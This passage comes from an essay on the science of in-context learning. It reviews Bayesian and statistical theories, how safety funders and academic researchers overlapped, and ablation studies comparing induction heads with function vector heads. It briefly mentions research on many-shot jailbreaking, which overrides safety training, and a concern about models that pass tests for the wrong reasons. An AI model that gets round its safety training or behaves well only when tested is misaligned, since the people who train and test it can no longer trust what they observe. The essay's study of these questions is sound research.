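Two earlier results seemed to conflict, since models had failed on unseen concepts in GINC but succeeded on unseen functions in the linear regression experiments. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that whether a model succeeds on unseen tasks depends on how many different tasks it trains on.

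They used linear functions with eight coefficients and noisy outputs, and limited training to a fixed set of M functions. The advantage of this set-up is that the ideal predictor has a known formula, in fact two of them. A Bayesian who knows that only the M training functions can occur will average those functions, with each one counting in proportion to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

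where σ² is the variance of the noise. A Bayesian who allows for every possible linear function will use ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs and y the outputs. Raventós and colleagues could therefore check which of the two a trained transformer resembled.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the first Bayesian, doing very well on the functions it had been trained on and badly on new ones. With many more, it moved towards ridge regression and could handle new functions. The effect of training on more examples of the same functions reversed sharply at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below the threshold, more examples made the model more like the first Bayesian, and above it they made the model more like ridge regression.

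Ridge regression is the wrong answer to the training problem, because averaging the M known functions gives a lower training loss. The transformer generalised, but it didn't do quite what it was trained to do. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning. They also called the ability "potentially harmful", because the learning algorithm emerges from training without anyone building it in. A version of the safety worry had therefore appeared in at least one academic paper's introduction by 2023, though the experiment would make sense without it.

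Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would prefer the answer with the higher training loss. They worked at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton, and took their approach from cognitive science, where "rational analysis" means explaining behaviour as the best response to a problem under limited resources. They called the two Bayesians the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G, and proposed that a transformer's output is a blend:

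prediction = σ(η) M + (1 − σ(η)) G

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G measure how complicated each predictor is, estimated from its file size after compression with ordinary software. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the network.

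Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term matters most and the simpler generalising predictor dominates. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more, and it can eventually replace the generalising predictor. This explains why some models learn in context for a while and then lose the ability, as Chan and colleagues observed. With more training tasks there is more to memorise, so K_M is larger and the switch happens later.

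Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers across 11 training runs in each case, and the formula predicted the transformer's outputs very closely, including in conditions they hadn't used for the fit. In linear regression it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. They never looked at the network's weights. The formula also gave new predictions, for instance that the time until memorisation takes over should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and this mostly held up. They contradicted Raventós and colleagues on one point, finding that the model slowly drifts back towards memorising even with very many tasks.

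They admit that two predictors account for nearly all of the network's behaviour in the settings they studied, and that the link they assume between compressed file size and difficulty for a transformer is crude. Still, their formula predicts a network's behaviour throughout training with only three free parameters, which most theories in this field cannot do.

### Are real language models Bayesian?

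All of these networks were trained on artificial data. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave real language models a test that any Bayesian should pass if the order of the data doesn't matter.

Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have results so far. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 and decides from the completed trial whether to carry on. The invented patients contain no new information about the drug. So if the company repeats the exercise many times, the model's average prediction for patient 100 should be the same as its prediction for patient 51. In symbols,

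p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Under the martingale property, a model's predictions stay the same on average as it generates more data. If a model violates this property, its predictions shift on average, as though its own output were new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. In the simplest case, the models had to continue a sequence of 50 results from a biased coin.

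| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Coin, 25 further results | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin, 100 further results | Violations were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models shown, both deviated |

GPT-3.5 also deviated from the reference Bayesian in further runs on the bell-curve data. In a separate test on the coin data, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as observations increased. The largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. They suggest that later training to follow instructions may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less Bayesian.

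The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues make the same general point, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers. The failures on the bell curve are harder to dismiss, because those continuations were only half as long as the data in the prompt.

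Medical data provide some independent support. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) estimated a language model's implicit prior (before it saw examples) and posterior (after it saw them), then calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule would give. The two posteriors matched on some data sets but not on others. The method assumes that the model predicts with a linear formula when told to, so a mismatch could also mean that it used some other formula.

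Theorists reply that calling in-context learning (ICL) "Bayesian" means little without stating the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues make this point under the heading "Is ICL Bayesian? Depends on the Assumptions." Ridge regression is optimal under a prior that allows any linear function, but not under one limited to the training tasks. Once Wurgaft and colleagues allowed for a preference for simple predictors, the behaviour that Raventós and colleagues had called non-Bayesian looked approximately Bayesian.

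This is a good answer to the regression experiments but not to the martingale test, because every Bayesian who treats the data as independent draws from one unknown source has the martingale property, whatever the prior. A defender of the theory can reasonably deny that the model treats the data that way. Word order matters a great deal in ordinary text, and the original theory by Xie and colleagues was about documents from hidden Markov models, in which successive examples aren't independent. A perfect Bayesian who assumed that kind of dependence could fail the test too. So the test refutes the claim that language models do Bayesian inference on examples as if they were independent draws, which the hidden-concept theory never quite claimed.

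This defence makes the theory harder to refute. Almost any behaviour is Bayesian under some set of assumptions, so the theorist needs to state the assumptions in advance and derive predictions from them. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for small networks. Nobody has done it as convincingly for a language model trained on real text, and it isn't obvious how to, since no one can list the tasks in such a model's training data.

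Some theorists object to the toy settings too. In *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, Tang, Peng and Huang (2025) complain that most of the insights come from simplified problems such as linear regression, whereas real models work with meanings. They took the numerical representations that a real language model produces for each question and possible answer, and calculated how well a separate procedure could learn a task from them. Their bound on the error grows with the number of dimensions in the representation and shrinks with the number of examples. It is also smaller when the examples resemble the question, which gives a rule for choosing examples. But Tang and colleagues designed the procedure themselves, so the bound needn't hold for what the language model does on its own.

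Statistical work of this sort continues. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, treat the language model as a statistician who picks the parameters that make the examples most likely. For n examples, the expected gap between the model's predictions and the truth is then about r/n, where for a common family of distributions

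r = ½ tr(J_query · J̄_examples⁻¹)

J is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the answer to a question depends on the parameters, and J̄ is its average over the examples. When the examples match the question in this respect, r is half the number of parameters. So with 20 parameters and 40 examples the gap would be about 0.25 nats, and with 80 examples about half that. The result is neat, but Liu and colleagues assume that the language model estimates parameters in this way, and people outside the theory would most like to know whether it does.

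Toy settings have the advantage that the right answer is known. Xie and colleagues could test their model on unseen concepts only because they had written the training data. Falck and colleagues used coin flips and bell curves for the same reason, though they list this choice as the main limitation of their study. The firmest results on induction heads also came from small networks, though these were trained on ordinary text.

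### What the theories and the circuit each explain

Wurgaft and colleagues divide research on in-context learning by whether it asks what strategy a model uses, when it uses it, how the network carries it out, or why the model learned it. They give induction heads as their example of "how". That division seems right, and it means safety labs and academics were mostly working on different questions.

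The academic theories explain several things that the circuit of two attention heads does not. They explain why ordinary text produces in-context learning while a typical labelled data set doesn't, why the ability can fade with more training, and when a model can handle a task that wasn't in its training data. They also give formulas for how fast predictions improve with more examples, which later researchers extended to prompts with very many examples.

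The theorem of Xie and colleagues assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly, so it doesn't distinguish a one-layer transformer from a two-layer one. It also doesn't predict that in-context learning will appear in a short window of training, or that removing a particular part of the network will destroy it. Repeated strings of random tokens are another problem for the hidden-concept theory in its simplest form. Such a string resembles no document in the training data, but models with induction heads continue it correctly. A defender could count "repetition" as one more concept, but the induction-head account predicts the result without that addition.

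Theories that only predict outputs have a more general limit. Two networks could give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, and the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would fit both equally well. The difference hardly matters for most scientific purposes, but it is very important to anyone worried, as Anthropic was, about a model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons.

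Given the academic record, the theory of few-shot learning would very likely exist today even if no safety lab had worked on the subject. The record is much weaker evidence that academics would have found the induction circuit. Their experiments compared a model's predictions with those of an ideal statistician, or measured how its accuracy changed with the training data, and neither requires knowing what any particular attention head does.

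## The case that the two groups cannot be separated

Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, helped pay for the first academic theory of in-context learning, the Bayesian account by Xie and colleagues. Stanford's data science initiative and AI laboratory also funded it. Xie and colleagues don't say what Open Philanthropy's award was for. But if a foundation known for its concern about AI risk helped fund the theory, safety and academia may not be separate groups, and there may be no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

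Open Philanthropy announced on 18 November 2025 that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving and that its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had set up, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It funds universities as well as non-profits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the foundation's grants for "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024 at more than $205 million.

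### Funder, employer and motive in ten papers

One award could be a fluke, so the table below lists ten papers, six of which have already come up. Of the other four, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified function vector heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied how induction heads form during training in *Birth of a Transformer*. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied prompts with hundreds of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) made the claim in their paper's title, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*.

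"Not checked" marks a gap in the table. It doesn't mean that a paper names no funder.

| Paper | Employer | Funders named | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Stanford | Open Philanthropy, a US defence fellowship, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Google, Toyota and four others | Improve pretraining and prompting |
| Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic | Not checked | Find harmful capabilities earlier |
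| Olsson and colleagues | Anthropic | Not checked | Help people be confident that networks are safe |
| Chan and colleagues | DeepMind | Not checked | Find which features of the data produce the ability |
| Garg and colleagues | Stanford | Open Philanthropy, NSF, US Department of Energy, a Stanford fellowship | Understand what a model can learn from a prompt |
| Von Oswald and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
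| Todd and colleagues | Northeastern University | Open Philanthropy, NSF, a Zuckerman fellowship; computing from the Center for AI Safety | Make models easier to audit, understand and control |
| Bietti and colleagues | Meta; Flatiron Institute | None | Make models more reliable |
| Anil and colleagues | Anthropic, at least in part | Not checked | Study an attack that overrides safety training |
| Yin and Steinhardt | University of California, Berkeley | Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety | Settle which mechanism drives few-shot learning |

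All four university papers name a funder with an interest in AI risk. Open Philanthropy funded Dimitris Tsipras, one of the Garg paper's two lead authors, and four of the Todd paper's six authors. Kayo Yin's fellowship is for research on "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster.

Four out of four is less striking than it sounds, because these are well-known papers rather than a random sample. Two come from Stanford and share an author, Percy Liang, and three share a funder. A random sample of the literature on in-context learning might look quite different. Still, this list makes it hard to cite the best academic work on the subject as proof of what academia does on its own.

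A paper's funding doesn't reliably show its motive. Yin's fellowship is the most explicitly safety-minded funding in the table, but Yin and Steinhardt give a scientific reason for their work. The fellowship also funded a criticism of a safety lab's best-known idea, because their result counted against the view that Anthropic's induction heads drive few-shot learning.

Todd and colleagues are harder to classify. They open with the lambda calculus, a mathematical theory of functions from the 1930s, and present their finding as something similar inside language models. They mention auditing and controlling models only in a short ethics note near the end, where they also warn that "bad actors" could use the same knowledge to make models misbehave. Whether this makes the paper safety-motivated depends on how much weight one gives that note. Bietti and colleagues want more reliable models and mention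 hallucinations and reasoning errors, which sounds more like engineering. But reliability and safety overlap, and two careful readers could sort these papers differently.

### What an acknowledgement can show

An acknowledgement shows that researchers received money, but not that their research depended on it. Xie and colleagues list nine sources of support, and nobody outside the group can tell which, if any, they could have done without.

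Accepting a funder's money also does not mean sharing its motive. Sang Michael Xie held a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, which the US Department of Defense funds, and his co-author Tengyu Ma had support from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. If the Open Philanthropy award makes the paper safety research, the same reasoning makes it military and retail research too.

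The acknowledgements suggest different degrees of dependence. "Partially supported" suggests little, but Garg and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy "funded" Tsipras, with NSF giving partial support, and "funded" sounds more like a salary. Without that money he might have worked on something else, or he might have found another grant and written the same paper. The experiments themselves were cheap, since the main model had 9.5 million parameters and the group ran it on a Stanford cluster.

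The strongest case that academic research depended on safety organizations is the work of Todd and colleagues, who tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and thanked the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, for computing resources. Few university groups have the machines for work on that scale. But the researchers don't say in their acknowledgement how much of the computing came from the Center or whether Northeastern could have supplied it.

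Funders also choose whom to fund. A foundation that looks for strong researchers will be acknowledged in good papers, including papers that those researchers would have written anyway. So the pattern in the table could mean that safety money produced good academic work, or that it went to academics who were already doing good work.

An acknowledgement can also understate a connection, because it records who funded the work but not who supplied the idea. The references are better evidence of where the idea came from.

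### Ideas crossed by a different route

The paper by Xie and colleagues received safety funding but, as far as anyone can tell, did not draw on ideas from safety research. Its model of documents comes from topic models, a standard tool for sorting texts by subject, and from work on hidden Markov models that goes back to 1966. Its theorem extends classical results on when a Bayesian's beliefs settle on the right answer. The paper also appeared before Anthropic had published anything on circuits.

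Bietti and colleagues, by contrast, name no outside funder, and most of them worked at Meta, which is not a safety lab. But they study the induction head, a mechanism they take from the two Anthropic papers. They also take from those papers the term "residual stream" for the running total of information that a transformer keeps at each position.

In the other university papers, both money and ideas passed between the two groups. Garg and colleagues found that if they didn't start with easy problems, the model's loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply. They compared this with the jump that Olsson and colleagues had attributed to induction heads, and suggested examining the model just before and after the fall. They also noted that Anthropic used "in-context learning" in a broader sense than they did. They cite a post by Lovre Pesut on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety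 researchers publish, about how well GPT-3 fits small data sets given in its prompt.

Todd and colleagues combined methods from several sources, and it would be hard to assign the combination to either community. They wrote out each attention head's contribution in the form that Elhage and colleagues had used. They identified the heads that mattered using causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had described in 2001 and other academics had already applied to language models. They interpreted the results partly with the "logit lens", a technique from the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist.

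Researchers also worked across the two groups. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt published the main challenge to induction heads as an explanation of few-shot learning. They measured induction heads with software that Neel Nanda had written with Joseph Bloom, and they thank Nanda for feedback. Nanda had co-written both Anthropic papers and helped propose the explanation they were challenging. He and Jacob Steinhardt had already worked together on *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), along with Tom Lieberum, who had written one of the two replications of the induction-head work.

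### The view that the communities stood apart

Several academics remember this period very differently. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

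The distance was partly deliberate. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were that they were too busy or didn't know how to write such papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complained to the publication Transformer that conferences are slow, with even the fastest taking about three months. Anthropic first published both of its induction-head papers on its own website.

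In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". Most narrowly, it means work that makes a causal claim about how a model functions, and more loosely, any study of a model's internals. It can also mean a particular cultural movement or the whole field of interpretability. They argue that these meanings arose from "a critical divide within the interpretability community", in which a separate mechanistic community developed alongside the older one in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

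The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that NLP researchers accused the newer mechanistic researchers of "rediscovering" methods that NLP had already refined, and that the mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed explanations went deeper. Probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to find out what information a model's internal state contains, long predates the mechanistic movement, but people now often call it a mechanistic method. The review also says that both communities share the goal of AI safety, which seems wrong for much of the older work, such as the study of BERT by Clark and colleagues.

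These sources aren't neutral. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe work at universities and have a stake in how people remember the older work. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but the article criticises the network that Coefficient Giving funds, which if anything makes the criticism more believable.

A bigger limitation is that most of the specific complaints come from NLP researchers who study the insides of models. These accounts don't describe how the Bayesian and statistical theorists, a different set of academics, got on with safety researchers. The references in the paper by Garg and colleagues suggest that at least some of these theorists were reading Anthropic's work within months.

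So both descriptions can be accurate, because money and ideas move between the groups more easily than friendships and conference invitations do. A professor can accept a grant without ever attending the funder's events, and a theorist can cite a paper from a company's website without knowing anyone who works there.

The separation has also faded, partly because of money. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. She and Wiegreffe had joked in their paper about why NLP academics took up the mechanistic label: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Work from safety labs also entered academic venues. Anil and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a main academic machine learning conference, where Rylan Schaeffer, one of the 14 authors, helped answer the reviewers.

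### What the overlap does to the comparison

The overlap seriously weakens any comparison by employer. All four university papers in the table came from researchers with some exposure to safety research, so they can't serve as a control group for what academia would have found without it.

This limits the argument that academics would have explained few-shot learning anyway. The theorists needed nothing from the safety labs, but the record gives less support to the claim that their theory would exist in the same form, or as early, without money from safety funders. Papers from industrial laboratories don't fully solve the problem. Most accounts treat DeepMind as an ordinary scientific employer, but the publication Transformer describes it as one of the places where people who wanted to work on alignment went in the early 2010s.

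Comparing papers by their research questions avoids most of this problem, because readers can identify the question without knowing who funded the work. Xie and colleagues asked why training on ordinary text would let a model use examples in a prompt, and their question would be the same if Toyota had funded all of the work. Olsson and colleagues asked which attention heads lower the loss late in a text, and whether anything in their models looked like a learned optimiser.

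Comparing by research question also handles mixed cases better. Yin and Steinhardt's work counts as academic by employer and as safety work by funder. It tests a claim Anthropic made in 2022 about what drives in-context learning, so by question it belongs to a line of research that a safety lab started. That doesn't settle whether someone else would have started the same line a little later.

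## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models

The credit Anthropic deserves for the induction head depends partly on whether Olsson and colleagues were right about it. They claimed that trained transformers contain a circuit that finds an earlier match and copies what came next. More tentatively, they claimed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The first claim has held up. The second looks wrong if it means few-shot learning, as many readers assumed, and it remains unproven for large models in the sense Olsson and colleagues intended.

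### The circuit exists, but it is messier than the diagram

Researchers at Redwood Research tested the simple account of the circuit with a method they call causal scrubbing. Any explanation of a model implies that some information doesn't matter, so replacing that information should do no harm. The researchers run the model on one text and, wherever the explanation implies that information is irrelevant, substitute the corresponding numbers from a run on another, randomly chosen text. The explanation passes if the model still predicts as well as before. Worse predictions mean that the model was using something the explanation left out.

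They applied this to a two-layer model without MLPs, which had two induction heads, and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text altogether. They scored each hypothesis by how much of that gap it closed:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160)

| Hypothesis | Share recovered |
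|---|---|
| The head copies only the token it attends to | 90% |
| At earlier positions, the head matches only on what the previous-token head put there | 79% |
| At the current position, the head matches only on the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

In a very small model, the simple hypothesis explains about a third of what induction heads contribute. This test is stricter than Redwood's earlier replication, which replaced only the attention pattern. To do better, the researchers had to allow for first-layer heads that attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and for matches on up to three consecutive tokens instead of one. In their summary, they report that the refined hypothesis recovered 89%, while the detailed results give 91% for a loose version and 86% for a more exact one. Before publishing, they asked some of the people behind the induction-head paper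 to guess how the simple hypothesis would do. The guesses were roughly right, so these specialists evidently knew that it left a lot out.

The heads also appear at the point in training when Olsson and colleagues said they would. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. In most of the models they checked, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens. Immediately afterwards, the models learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732, a task whose circuit includes induction heads.

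Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026 with *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model. Induction heads in the model's early layers mostly copy literally, and those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of them handles rhyme: at "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem, because the two words share a vowel sound, and makes a line break more likely to come next. Other heads match words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

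The rhyming head matches loosely but copies just as a literal induction head does. Redwood's results for the tiny model show a similar split, with the copying part of the simple account scoring 90% and the matching parts scoring lower. This supports the guess by Olsson and colleagues that large models do induction on things that merely resemble each other. It also makes induction heads harder to count, because Luger and colleagues found that the usual induction score, which looks for exact repeats, doesn't track the looser kind.

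### Function vectors

Copying alone can't explain how models answer some few-shot prompts. If the prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the answer "small" isn't there to copy. In October 2023, two groups described something else models do with such prompts.

Todd and colleagues used a four-step procedure to look for attention heads that carry information about which task, such as antonyms, the examples show.

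1. Run the model on many antonym prompts and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might go with "short". The examples no longer show the task, and the model does badly.
3. On a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

   effect of head a = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

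4. Average this effect over many tasks, take the heads with the largest values, and add up their average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of its 448 heads. They then added the vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers as it read a prompt that didn't show the task. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

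| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model gets right when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it.

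Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They wrote prompts in the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and saved the model's whole internal state at the last arrow, at an intermediate layer. They used a dummy question when extracting this state so that it wouldn't contain information about the real question. Then they gave the model only the real question and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, whereas the models reached only 10–20% without examples or a saved state.

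In their best experiment, they gave the model examples of one task, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet, and inserted the vector for another, such as converting to capitals. The model did the inserted task 77–95% of the time, depending on the pair of tasks. So the examples apparently affect the answer mostly through a compressed summary of the task, which is very different from looking up a similar example and copying what followed it.

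Neither group explained how a model builds the vector or how later layers use it. Hendel and colleagues also studied only simple tasks with one-token answers. Two years later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still called the mechanism poorly understood and conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

### Ablating each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt asked which of the two candidate mechanisms few-shot learning depends on. They scored every attention head in 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) on how strongly it does induction on repeated random tokens and on how much it helps, as measured by the method of Todd and colleagues. They took the top 2% on each score, which is about 20 heads in the largest models.

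The sets of strongest induction heads and strongest function vector heads have no heads in common in seven models, and overlap by only 5–15% in the other five. But induction scores and function vector scores are related, because a typical function vector head still does more induction than 90–95% of all heads in its model. So if removing the strongest induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the cause could be that some of those heads also carry function vectors.

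Yin and Steinhardt replaced between 1% and 20% of models' attention heads with their average outputs, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy, but less than removing function vector heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the other induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. By contrast, removing function vector heads still substantially reduced accuracy when the strongest induction heads were kept. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

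This is good evidence, but the comparison slightly favours function vector heads. A head gets a high function vector score by improving few-shot answers, so it's not very surprising that few-shot answers get worse without it. Yin and Steinhardt partly guarded against this by choosing the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on others, but they still selected function vector heads for their effect on the outcome and induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens.

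The way the heads develop during training is some evidence that induction heads matter. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. These steps correspond to roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens, at the 2.1 million tokens per step that Tigges and colleagues report. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when the induction heads appear, long before the function vector heads do, and then keeps rising. Many function vector heads also start out as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remain induction heads, and gradually change. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head become an induction head.

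Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, which a model learns early because it is simple and later replaces with something better. Alternatively, the same heads may perform both induction and the function vector role, and only seem to switch as their attention spreads. They prefer the stepping-stone account because function vector heads with little sign of induction matter a great deal, which is hard to explain if the useful heads are the ones that combine the two. But that account doesn't explain the function vector heads that never do much induction at any stage. Yin and Steinhardt left it to future work to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

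### Tasks on which induction heads matter

Seven months earlier, Crosbie and Shutova (2024), at the University of Amsterdam, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, they removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They tested the models on tasks that involved sorting items under meaningless labels. In one task, "X H X H" is "Foo" because the letters repeat, and "Z E W F" is "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar".

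They also tried a narrower intervention that kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. This blocks the induction pattern and leaves the rest of the head working. The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 1% removed |
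|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

About ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads account for most of its ability on the letter patterns. Accuracy on the word pairs is more robust, but it fell to 69.4% without the top 3% of induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova found similar effects on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of its heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 64% if the removed heads were induction heads and by 12% if they were chosen at random.

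Part of the disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt is about method. Crosbie and Shutova didn't check whether the heads they removed also carried function vectors, and Yin and Steinhardt got a similar drop until they made that check. Blocking the induction pattern doesn't really separate the two mechanisms either, even though it targets what an induction head does. At the colon where the model must give its answer, the intervention hides the tokens that followed earlier colons, which are the labels. Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads attend mainly to the example answers, here the labels, so the same intervention would disrupt those heads too.

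The difference in tasks may matter as much. In the Amsterdam experiments, the right answer is always one of a few labels, such as "Foo" or "Bar", and it has usually appeared in the prompt several times, so a head can solve the problem by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used, such as antonyms and capital cities, need a word that isn't in the prompt, so copying probably matters less for them. Crosbie and Shutova say that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism, because disabling one part of a model never can.

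Another reason for caution about these ablations is that one head can have several functions. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that tracks line length, links the two halves of years such as 1776, and joins the pieces of long words. Removing such a head removes all three abilities at once. An ablation shows that something in the head mattered, but the researcher's label may describe only part of what the head does.

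### How much depends on the definition

Strictly speaking, few-shot accuracy on antonyms doesn't test Olsson and colleagues' broad claim, which is about the fall in loss at later tokens in the context. Yin and Steinhardt think this difference in measures is the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

Their results on the original measure are somewhat better for induction heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the fall in loss more than ablating function vector heads did, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In models smaller than 160 million parameters, ablating either kind had no more effect than ablating random heads. This is strange because Olsson and colleagues had their strongest causal evidence in small models, although many of those models had no MLPs. Showing that induction heads matter more than function vector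 heads also falls far short of showing that they account for most of the fall in loss. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, about half the size of the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) were partly responsible for readers' misunderstanding. They were explicit about their measure, but they also presented a head that sorted "April fish" from "grey bird" by following examples, which encourages readers to think of few-shot learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) credit the 2022 paper with tracing "the majority" of in-context learning to induction heads, but omit the hedges that came with the claim.

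A defender could instead broaden the definition of an induction head to cover more of the evidence. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables rather than tokens. Other heads turn tokens into variables beforehand and variables back into tokens afterwards. If these symbolic heads and the rhyming head count as induction heads, then induction explains much more of what large models do. But the broader definition also makes the claim vaguer, and part of its original appeal was that it was precise enough to be proven wrong.

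On balance, the broad claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models was useful but mistaken, or at best half true. For few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, function vector heads matter more than induction heads in every model above the smallest size tested. Induction heads may well be essential for tasks that reuse labels from the prompt, but confirming this requires a test that separates them from function vector heads. The contribution is somewhat less valuable as an explanation of few-shot learning, but almost as valuable as the discovery of a mechanism.

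### What theorists did with the induction head

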